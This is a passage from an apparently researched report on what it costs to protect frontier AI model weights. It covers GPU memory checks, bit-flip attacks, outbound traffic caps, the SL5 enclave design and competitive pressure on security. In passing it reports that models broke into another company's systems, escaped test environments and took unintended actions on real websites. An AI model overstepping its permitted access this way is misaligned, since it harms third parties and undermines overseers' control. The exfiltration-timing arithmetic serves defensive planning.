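Software checks work on existing GPUs. cuCatch, a debugging tool that Nvidia researchers presented in 2023, uses the compiler to add checks to a program and the driver to track each block of memory. It slowed programs by 19% on average. Guardian, a research system from 2024, divides a GPU's memory between customers and rewrites their programs so that each can access only its own customer's part. It slowed machine-learning software by 9% on average and 12% at most. However, it doesn't stop a program from overwriting its own data.

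Other designs move the checks into new circuits. In GPUShield, from 2022, the driver gives each block of memory an identifier and records its limits in a table, and the hardware looks up the limits when a program uses the block. Simulations showed little slowdown. In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and Stephenson (2025) argue that GPUShield and cuCatch use too much memory or scale poorly. Their own design combines compiler analysis with a small on-chip store of information about the blocks in use. It slows programs by 2.3% on average, or by 2.2% in a hardware-only version that works without recompiling them. No GPU on sale contains these circuits, so the figures are predictions.

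The difference would be large in serving. If the GPU computes for 16 of the 20 milliseconds in a decode step, a 19% slowdown in that computation adds 3 milliseconds, or 15%, to the step. A 2.3% slowdown adds about 2%. These averages come from mixed sets of GPU programs, so the slowdown for a language model could be smaller or larger.

### Error-correcting memory

Correct software can still fail if an attacker flips bits in the GPU's memory. Researchers have used such flips to make a model less accurate and to reach other users' data on a shared GPU. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can repair one wrong bit and detect two.

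*GPUHammer* (2025) found that turning on error correction on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, made machine-learning programs 3% to 10% slower, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and took up 6.5% of the memory, about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Error correction is off by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with it turned off, and attributed this to the lost speed and memory.

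*GPUThor* (2026) defeated error correction on workstation GPUs, although *GPUHammer* had concluded that it could stop the attack with reasonable overhead. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but an operator who shares a workstation card between customers can lose up to 10% of its speed and still be at risk. Giving each customer a separate card avoids the known attacks, which need hostile code on the same GPU.

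The A6000's figures don't apply to large AI clusters because GPUs such as the H100 and B300 use a different type of memory, HBM, which normally has dedicated space for the extra bits. These clusters routinely use error correction, mainly against accidental faults. *Beam* lists memory errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair among the causes of failed jobs. Each failure wasted time, but without error correction the run could have continued with corrupted data.

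## What does cutting off or rate-limiting a cluster's network cost?

Limiting or cutting a cluster's outside connection barely slows the GPUs inside it. The larger effects are that a company can no longer easily train one model across several sites, and researchers lose time getting code approved and working without the internet. Anthropic has been testing how much time its researchers would lose, but has not published a figure.

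### How a slow exit delays theft

A thief who has broken into a cluster still has to copy the weights out. With a cap on outbound traffic:

shortest time to copy the weights = size of the weights / outbound limit

In a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Copying 2 terabytes takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 44 hours at 100 megabits and 185 days at 1 megabit. At roughly four bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer is only about 4 kilobytes, so a model can keep answering under a limit that makes stealing its weights slow.

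The limit only gives defenders time to notice the theft, and a thief can shorten that time by shrinking the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. A limit meant to give defenders a week might then give them less than two days.

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began limiting outbound network traffic from the computing environments that hold model weights. Its security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Many of the other controls followed established practice, but the company called the limits more experimental. It described the first version as preliminary and expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into many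 of its other systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

To set the limits, Anthropic's engineers had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. Anthropic said in its announcement that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is probably also much of the work, because a company can't set a low limit until it has moved or trimmed every large legitimate flow, such as logs and backups.

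The February 2026 report still lists the limits, but says only that they make theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic did not design this set of protections to stop state hackers with new attack methods, or insiders with access to the weights. The report doesn't give the size of the limits or their effect on the speed of Anthropic's systems.

### A network with no outside connection

The most detailed public plan for going further is the SL5 Standard, whose first draft, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force that wrote it is a project of the institute that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security officials. The task force wants US companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to turn on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. The draft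 therefore covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They argue that such a company would increasingly earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because their design puts no public service on the protected network.

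The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by doubly encrypted links. The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the most capable models. Any work that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, serving, fine-tuning and interpretability research (studying a model's internals to find out how it works).

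Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware caps how fast data can leave, so the cap still holds if an attacker takes over the software or goes unnoticed. Anything too large for the capped connection has to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. The draft leaves each company to choose a cap that makes theft impractically slow for the size of its model, and the right threshold is still an open question.

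Enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. This includes the individual routines that run on the GPU, because an attacker who controls the host computer could otherwise combine several harmless routines into one that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the GPU's firmware could check that routines run in an approved order, or many routines could be merged into a few large ones that the company has checked in advance. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either proposed defence would work for normal training and serving.

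### Computing inside an enclave

Limiting outbound traffic barely slows work that stays inside the enclave, because gradients, stored data and cached prompts all move within one building, where the limit doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to incoming data either. A 4-kilobyte answer crosses a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about a third of a millisecond, far less time than the model takes to write it. Users would notice a delay only when the connection was nearly full and answers had to queue.

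Other parts of the standard do slow the GPUs. Accelerators in an enclave must encrypt all traffic between chips, so a training run on B200s could still take 11% to 13% longer, the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential mode. The true figure may differ because current chips don't meet the whole standard. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU itself to control who can read its memory, but on Blackwell this depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment. Nobody can benchmark the full standard until a manufacturer builds a chip that meets it.

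Requiring signed code can also leave GPUs idle. Suppose a 90-day training run stops 30 times (an invented number) because of software faults, and each fix takes two hours longer to test and sign than on an ordinary cluster. The run then loses 60 hours, or 2.8% of its planned length. A company could reduce this loss by approving common fixes in advance.

### Training across several sites

The single-building rule is much more expensive for a company that needs several data centres to train one model. Take a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, an illustrative figure, and 1 terabyte of model updates:

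1 terabyte = 8 million megabits

8 million megabits / 100 megabits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

In the earlier example of training at two sites, the trillion-weight model produces 2 terabytes of gradients per step. Each site would need 44 hours to send them, compared with 40 seconds through a single 400-gigabit encryptor. A 90-day run would have time for only 48 exchanges, even if the GPUs computed instantly.

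A courier carrying 100 terabytes of encrypted disks on a ten-hour journey moves the equivalent of 22 gigabits per second, over 200 times the capped connection. But the data still takes ten hours to arrive, enough time for 2,400 training steps of 15 seconds each. The sites would have to train separately for thousands of steps and then combine models whose weights had diverged. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule, or may need methods quite different from today's.

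Small updates are faster to send. If two sites fine-tune a model with LoRA and the added weights total 1 gigabyte, the update crosses the same connection in 80 seconds. The connection might be fast enough to adapt an existing model, but not to train a new one from scratch by the usual methods.

Network limits that confine a training run to one site don't slow a company whose largest data centre can hold the whole run. A company that had planned to spread the run evenly over three sites would need about three times as long using only one, a far larger slowdown than any measured for training on real confidential-computing hardware. It could instead train a smaller model or build a bigger data centre, though power supply limits how big a single site can be.

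The same restriction applies to backups. A company that wants a copy of its weights at a second site, in case of fire or sabotage, would have to ship it on disks or fill the capped connection for days.

### When the output is as large as the model

An outbound limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls where it doesn't hold. A busy public service is one such case.

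If 500 million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, the service sends 1 trillion tokens, or about 4 terabytes of text, each day. Delivering those answers takes an average of 370 megabits per second, and more at busy times. At that average rate, a thief who replaced all the answers with weights could copy a 2-terabyte model in 12 hours.

Spreading the service over 20 data centres doesn't solve the problem. Each one needs only a twentieth of the traffic, so copying the whole model from one of them takes ten days. But each holds a full copy, so a thief who controlled all 20 could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and would again need only 12 hours.

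Replacing every answer would be obvious, so a careful thief might take only 1% of the traffic, which would stretch the theft to 50 days. Checking that each outgoing message really is an answer therefore protects a public service more than the cap does. A thief could try to defeat that check by hiding data in ordinary-looking text, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for this too.

A company that uses its model only for internal research has less text to send. Even so, thousands of AI agents produce a lot of it, and the standard suggests several ways to reduce the amount that leaves an enclave:

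- Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can run inside the enclave as well.
- Software in the enclave can delete the model's reasoning text, which is often much longer than the answer, before the answer leaves.
- It can also combine results or extract only the part that someone needs.
- The strongest model can write a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave can carry it out.

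The table shows how much these steps could help a company with 10,000 agents that each produce 50 tokens per second. All the workloads are invented, and the last column applies if the company sets its limit just high enough for the traffic it needs.

| Workload | Outbound traffic | Shortest time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Public service, 1 trillion tokens a day | 370 Mbit/s | 12 hours |
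| Same service, text compressed to a quarter | 93 Mbit/s | 2 days |
| 10,000 internal agents, all output | 16 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| Same agents, reasoning removed (90% of output) | 1.6 Mbit/s | 116 days |
| Same agents, summaries only (1% of output) | 0.16 Mbit/s | Over 3 years |

Removing the reasoning text takes almost no computing, but researchers often read it to learn why a model failed or whether it is misbehaving. They would have to read it inside the enclave or rely on a monitoring program there. Summaries leave out details that someone may later need. Handing a plan to a weaker model could be the most damaging option, because the weaker model may make mistakes the stronger one would have avoided.

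Some research data can't be reduced to short text. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the numbers that a model's layers produce. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, the numbers for one token take up 2 megabytes, about half a million times as much as the token's text. Sending the numbers for a 1,000-token passage out of the enclave would take almost three minutes at 100 megabits per second and 4.4 hours at 1 megabit per second. These researchers would therefore have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave, where the rules on code are strictest.

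### Code approval, missing tools and slower debugging

Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and change something. The standard bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so every change has to be tested and signed first. If a researcher needs 20 attempts to find a fault and each takes five minutes, the job takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. With a half-hour wait for approval before each attempt, it takes nearly 12 hours. The researcher can do other work while waiting, but the answer still arrives a day later.

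Thiergart and colleagues limit this problem by keeping most experiments out of the enclaves. In the wider SL5 Network, people can try out code that hasn't had full human review, and AI models can run their own experiments on confined machines. The delays therefore mainly affect people who need to work directly with the most capable model's weights.

The air gap prevents researchers on the network from looking up error messages online, downloading software libraries or using outside AI services. New datasets, code and even prompts must first go through a separate staging area, where automated tools look for hidden attacks, such as training examples that would make a model misbehave later. People then review what the tools flag, and false alarms add to the wait. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available detectors can't stop sophisticated attackers.

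An AI company may lose less from restricting a cluster's network than other organisations would, because it can run its own models inside that network. A good coding model can answer many of the questions that researchers would otherwise look up online, although its knowledge goes out of date unless someone brings in new material.

The rooms will also slow people down. Every computer on the network, including those in remote offices, must be in a shielded area built to rules based on those for US intelligence facilities. These areas normally have no windows, and staff can't use wireless devices or make video calls there. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five clearance levels needs a constant escort. That level is meant for the small group who look after the weights. Taken literally, the rule means most researchers would need an escort all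 day. If one escort could watch five people, a team of 100 would need 20 escorts. A later draft may well relax the escort rule.

### Has anyone measured the lost time?

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much their design would slow research. Ten months before their draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) warned in a talk, *Security*, that the extreme separation of information in many US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Thiergart also doubted that top engineers would agree to move to remote data centres, an objection the draft partly addresses by allowing protected offices in cities such as San Francisco. Thiergart works with the companies' security teams, so these are informed judgements, but Thiergart gave no measurements.

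Anthropic has come closest to a direct test. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned in February 2026 to consider a very small "mock secure research environment" that would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and physical security, to show how they affected productivity. By May, after early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first cost analysis from May to September to work on other security improvements.

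In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built the prototype. Its staff had spent most of their effort on environments where they run workloads to test how much productivity they lose. The company now plans to move some model-serving systems into isolated environments "in the near future", so it seems to consider isolation more practical for serving than it did in May, at least on a limited scale. It hasn't published the test results. The prototype largely left out the physical controls, so any figures it publishes won't include the time that researchers lose to escorts and shielded rooms.

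In 2025, Anthropic said that milder rules, which required extra code reviews and signatures, had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. This is limited evidence about stricter rules, because Anthropic gave no data and its engineers still had internet access and could write code interactively. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, while it strengthened its sandboxes, shows that a sudden change can cause a significant delay, but it is little evidence of how much such rules slow everyday work.

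Timing probably matters too. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security at AI companies, argues that such measures hurt productivity more when a company waits until they are urgent, because engineers then have to use whatever the security team can build quickly. An early trial lets volunteers find the worst problems before everyone depends on the system. Anthropic's prototype could serve that purpose even if the company never isolates its whole research network.

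Government laboratories have run isolated supercomputers for classified work for decades, so they are a natural place to look for better numbers. A useful study would compare similar teams doing the same tasks on open and isolated networks, and would count the waiting time for approvals and file transfers separately. Even good figures would need adjusting for AI companies, because a team that runs a well-established simulation for years can wait a week for a new software library much more easily than one that changes its training code every day.

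## Does competition lead AI companies to go without these protections?

Competition probably weakens security at AI companies, but the GPU slowdown from security measures doesn't seem to be the main reason. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say their plans depend partly on what rivals do. But OpenAI has accepted safeguards that use more computing power than encryption would, and technical gaps in confidential computing would slow its adoption even at a company with no rivals.

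### Why a company might spend too little

Encryption slows a company's own training, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that private firms are therefore likely to underinvest in security.

Suppose a protection costs $200 million in lost computing and makes theft 10 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the company expects to save only $100 million, so it goes without. Counting everyone's losses, the expected saving is $1 billion, five times the cost. (All these figures are invented.)

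Competition adds to the pressure to go without these protections, because a company that slows down may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. And if three companies have similar models but only two protect them, a thief can steal the third company's model, so the other two companies' protections spare the public very little harm.

But competition also gives a company a reason to protect its weights. IAPS notes that they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labour to produce, and a rival who stole them could catch up cheaply. The argument therefore implies that companies will have too little security, rather than none. It applies most strongly to security against thieves who would never compete for the company's customers, such as a terrorist group that wants a model's help with a weapon.

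### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution n teams would choose in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

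If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

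s × e / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n), or full safety if μ is at least e × n

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If μ is 2, two teams take every precaution, because skimping on safety gains them too little compared with the differences in their abilities.

More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the last example, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, because weak teams then take more risks. It rises to 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

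The model leaves out much that matters for security. No one in it tries to steal from the teams, the teams can't make agreements, and only the winner's carelessness causes harm. The model also assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, whereas training without encryption only makes theft somewhat more likely.

That last assumption has a large effect. If dropping a protection adds only a probability r of disaster, the same calculation gives full safety only when μ is at least e × n / r. With r at 10%, the threshold is ten times as high. Teams may therefore drop even a protection that sets them back only a little if they think it prevents little harm. Whether a setback is small depends on how it compares with the gaps between companies.

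### How many days of progress does protection cost?

One way to compare these costs is to ask how long general progress takes to make up for the lost computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After t days, the cost has fallen by a factor of 13 to the power t/365. Setting that equal to the slowdown factor gives:

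days of progress = 365 × ln(slowdown factor) / ln(13)

For a 3% throughput loss, the slowdown factor is 1/0.97, and the result is 365 × 0.0305 / 2.565, or about 4 days.

Epoch AI's rate measures how the cost of getting a given score changes, not how fast the best models improve, so it suits serving better than training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a slower rate that may suit training better. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The table uses both rates.

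| Protection | Slowdown factor | Days at 13-fold a year | Days at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched serving on eight GPUs, 3% throughput loss | 1.03 | 4 | 10 |
| 16-bit training on eight GPUs, 13% longer step | 1.13 | 17 | 41 |
| Monitoring that uses 20% as much computing as the monitored work | 1.20 | 26 | 61 |
| Unpatched serving, 40% throughput loss | 1.67 | 73 | 170 |

These are one-time setbacks only if a company's progress doesn't depend on how much computing its own researchers have. In that case, a company whose training steps take 13% longer stays about 17 days behind where it would have been, and doesn't lose another 17 days each year. If research speed were proportional to computing, a 3% throughput loss would set the company back 11 days every year, and a 13% longer step would set it back 42.

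The true delay could also be much smaller. A company can pay to avoid it by buying more GPUs, as long as chips and power are available. It can also protect only its most valuable models and run small experiments without encryption. Slower serving mainly reduces revenue, and it slows research only if serving and research need the same GPUs.

To apply the race model to these figures, suppose five companies have full enmity and their abilities are spread over 180 days of progress (an invented figure). If a protection delays a company by 17.4 days, μ is 180/17.4, or about 10.3. That is above the original threshold of 5, so every company keeps the protection. If the delay is 73 days, μ is about 2.5, and the companies take only half of the possible precautions.

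But if the protection prevents only a 10% chance of disaster, the threshold rises to 50, and the companies drop even the protection that delays them by 4 days, for which μ is 42. With lower enmity, at e = 0.2, the threshold falls to 10, and the companies narrowly keep the protection that delays them by 17 days.

The number of days therefore isn't enough to tell whether companies would go without encryption. Their choice also depends on how much risk they think encryption removes and how much they mind losing to each other, and nobody has measured either.

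### What the companies promise

The three companies publish frameworks that set out which protections they plan to use as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) openly makes the underinvestment argument, saying that if one developer paused to add protections and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

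In the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, including the outbound traffic limits, regardless of what its rivals do. For the whole industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare experts in developing biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

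Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

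Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Models that greatly help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons should have level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Models that substantially speed up AI development should have level 3, and models that can automate it should have level 4.

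Google weighs several of these levels against speed. It argues that higher security for models with dangerous cyber abilities is probably not worth the "costs to innovation", partly because defenders can use AI too. It also cites such costs for going no higher than level 2+ for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and level 3 for models that speed up AI development. It accepts substantial costs at level 4, but says the whole field must adopt that level. Google can also judge its security adequate if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. If every company used only that test, none would have to improve its security before the others did.

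OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

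OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development if the capabilities are "Critical". However, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify the response to Critical capabilities.

The companies have both weakened and strengthened their commitments since 2024:

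| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to protect less capable models from attempts to copy their abilities by collecting their answers | Those models were not yet dangerous enough |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added the clause about rivals | Rivals can change the risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security, instead of only the most sophisticated ones working for a state | Theft by insiders would add little to the risks that ASL-3 covers |
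| February 2026 | Anthropic | Turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the industry | One company can't keep overall risk low alone |
| April 2026 | Google | Raised security for misuse risks to level 2+ | Threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began rewriting its framework and tightened its sandboxes | A model broke into another company's systems, and a new model might have Critical cyber abilities |

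Two of the four changes that weakened commitments or made them more flexible cite other developers. The February 2026 change is the clearest case of competition affecting a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic had earlier presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant a company would delay alone. One argued that a promise to delay "if needed" would be strange if it implicitly depended on other companies delaying too.

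The May 2025 change is harder to interpret. Anthropic narrowed the standard, making it easier to meet, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. But it justified the change by the level of risk rather than by competition. It said that it expected misuse to come mostly from users who trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

A company can also change its promises without changing its practices. Anthropic hasn't said that it removed any security control in February 2026, and Google raised its standard for misuse while keeping its language about rivals.

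Promises that depend on the whole industry may never take effect. Twenty companies have agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, but only twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies also keep their security details secret, so rivals can't easily tell whether a condition has been met.

### What the companies have adopted

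Some large companies already use confidential computing or similar designs to run AI services. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices, and runs it on servers with its own chips. In 2025, Meta announced a WhatsApp service that uses confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's confidential GPUs, and Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses its own TPU chips. All three companies promise that even they can't read a user's data.

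These services show that large companies will accept some overhead when privacy helps them attract users. In that case, competition encourages security. It is unclear from these services whether companies would accept the same overhead to protect weights, which customers never see and seldom ask about.

Public sources describe more plans for protecting model weights than deployed protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for serving a model so that neither the cloud provider nor an intruder on the host can read the weights or the users' data. It doesn't describe a running system, and it leaves out training and the links between GPUs, where security measures cause some of the largest slowdowns.

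In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing across all its model research and development as one of seven possible security projects. It chose two others, a prototype of an isolated research environment and a way to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The second project has already led Anthropic to sign all the text its models produce internally. The choice suggests that confidential computing was not its most urgent security project, but it is unclear whether Anthropic passed over the study because confidential computing would slow its work.

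AI companies have adopted some protections even though they clearly hinder research. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Evaluations without the internet are less realistic, and Anthropic has to replace live sites with simulated ones or skip some tests.

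OpenAI accepted a larger delay after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Besides strengthening its sandboxes, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and its rivals faced more scrutiny after several models escaped from their test environments.

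OpenAI has accepted slowdowns that a company putting speed above everything else would not have. Its two-week pause was more than three times as long as the 4 days that a 3% throughput loss represents. The monitoring that OpenAI extended at the same time has an overhead of about 20%, compared with 13% for encrypted training on one server.

This is only partial evidence against the race argument. OpenAI acted after an incident, while encryption protects against a theft that may not have happened yet. A model that attacks other companies also creates immediate legal and commercial problems for its developer. If the race argument is correct, we would expect weak precautions before such an incident, and the incident is consistent with that.

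### Other reasons to go without confidential computing

According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, public documents suggest that only Nvidia's GPUs offer confidential computing on the chip itself. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs rely on protections elsewhere in the machine. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and OpenAI uses Nvidia GPUs and has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. A company that copies the same weights to several types of chip gains little from protecting only one of them.

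The technology is also new. Nvidia made confidential computing generally available on the H100 in 2024, but on Hopper GPUs it was poorly suited to large-scale training. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs came later. Companies plan their clusters years ahead, so they planned many of today's before a suitable product existed.

Using it well takes engineering time. Unpatched serving software can lose 30% to 40% of its throughput, and developers had to find and fix the causes one by one. A security team with limited staff may reasonably work on more basic weaknesses first, because an attacker will use the easiest way in. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly explains that the company postponed the isolated-network project because it expected other improvements to reduce risk more.

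Losing profiling is a bigger obstacle for training than for serving. If a profiler normally helps engineers make training 10% faster (an invented figure), losing it could slow training almost as much as the encryption does. Engineers could tune the software on unprotected GPUs first, but they would miss problems that appear only in confidential mode.

Even a company with no rivals might refuse to use confidential mode for frontier training, because it blocks the direct path between GPU memory and the network card, which carries data between servers. The company would have to commit thousands of GPUs to a set-up whose slowdown nobody has published.

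Companies may also doubt that confidential computing protects them well enough to be worth using. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial confidential computing doesn't cover physical attacks, although RAND's SL4 requires protection against them. Researchers have published attacks that recover secrets from trusted execution environments by tapping a server's memory. elsiejang1 also points out that some control data on the H100 stays unencrypted and that the timing of transfers could leak information.

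These limits matter more to a company that rents servers abroad, where the operator may be the attacker, than to one that controls its own building and mainly fears hackers who take over the host software. But a company in its own building also has less need for protection from the operator, so some companies would benefit little with or without these limits. IAPS adds that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. If a company expects the most capable states to get in anyway, it has little reason to adopt a partial defence against them.

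### Can the evidence separate competition from these causes?

Lost GPU speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. If it were, companies would start with the protections that slow GPUs least and leave out those that slow them most. Hardware can encrypt the network between ordinary servers using about 1% of its capacity, yet Lava Labs found that the fast networks in AI data centres are often unencrypted, while OpenAI uses monitoring that takes far more computing. The comparison is rough, because Lava Labs looked at the industry in general, and the monitoring guards against a different threat.

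Competition could still explain the missing network encryption if companies are short of time to build rather than GPU speed. IAPS describes operators building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and warns that adding security afterwards is harder and more expensive. An operator in a hurry may leave out encryption that would delay the opening by a month, even if it would hardly slow the GPUs. At Epoch AI's rate, a month's delay is equivalent to losing about 19% of throughput.

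The companies' statements support this broader form of the argument. Anthropic writes that its security and safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and that it publishes them partly to make sure the work gets done. Thiergart and colleagues say they tried to make the SL5 Standard "sensitive to competitive pressures". These statements show that competition influences decisions about security, but they don't show which protections companies would have adopted without it.

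Some of the technical causes may result from competition. A Google representative at an October 2025 workshop told elsiejang1 that more demand might get confidential computing added to the plans for TPUs. If every large customer asks for speed first, chip makers have little reason to add security, and the missing feature looks like a purely technical obstacle. But the demand doesn't have to be large. Nvidia began its research on confidential GPUs because one customer asked for it.

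Technical gaps are enough to explain why a company would not use confidential computing for training across many servers. They are a much weaker explanation for serving on a single Blackwell server, where patched software loses only about 3% of performance in favourable conditions. A company that still does not use it there is probably putting other work first, and competition may be one reason. Competition is likely to matter most for isolated networks, which take up researchers' time rather than GPU time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protections for research know-how to change how whole organisations work.

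The software patches of 2026 allow a better test of whether lost speed keeps companies from protecting their weights this way, because they cut the loss in serving from more than 30% to a few percent but left most of the other obstacles in place. If companies that already own Blackwell GPUs adopt the protection over the next year or two, lost speed was probably holding them back. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be engineering time, a mix of chip types or doubt about the benefit, and speeding up encryption further would change little.

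## Which changes in hardware and policy would lower the cost?

The most useful hardware change would let GPUs and network cards read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. Models would load faster and training across several servers would become more practical, but encryption would still slow the links between GPUs. Most policy proposals spread the burden of protection or impose it on competitors too. The main exception is publicly funded hardware research, which could reduce that burden.

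### Giving devices access to private memory

The PCIe standard now includes a protocol called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which could make bounce buffers unnecessary. A confidential virtual machine can use it to check a device and then grant it access to private memory. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, describes how AMD's version, SEV-TIO, is being added to Linux. Intel's version is TDX Connect. The process has four main steps:

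1. Trusted firmware or software gives the CPU and the device matching keys, and circuits at both ends then encrypt everything on the link.
2. The host assigns the device to the virtual machine and locks the device's settings.
3. The virtual machine checks the device's identity, firmware and settings, and accepts or rejects it.
4. If it accepts, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory.

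The first step, PCIe link encryption, is also called IDE. According to *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to add it to Linux, firmware on a separate processor manages the keys on AMD machines, while Intel and Arm use software in a protected CPU mode.

Link encryption alone protects against someone who taps the connection, but it leaves the bounce buffer in place. The large savings come with the fourth step, when the CPU no longer has to encrypt each block in software and copy it to shared memory. The table's estimates use transfer rates and examples from earlier sections and assume that a direct path would be as fast as an unprotected one, so real savings would be somewhat smaller.

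| Task | Through bounce buffers | With a direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Load 1 terabyte of weights onto a B300 | 90 s | 18 s |
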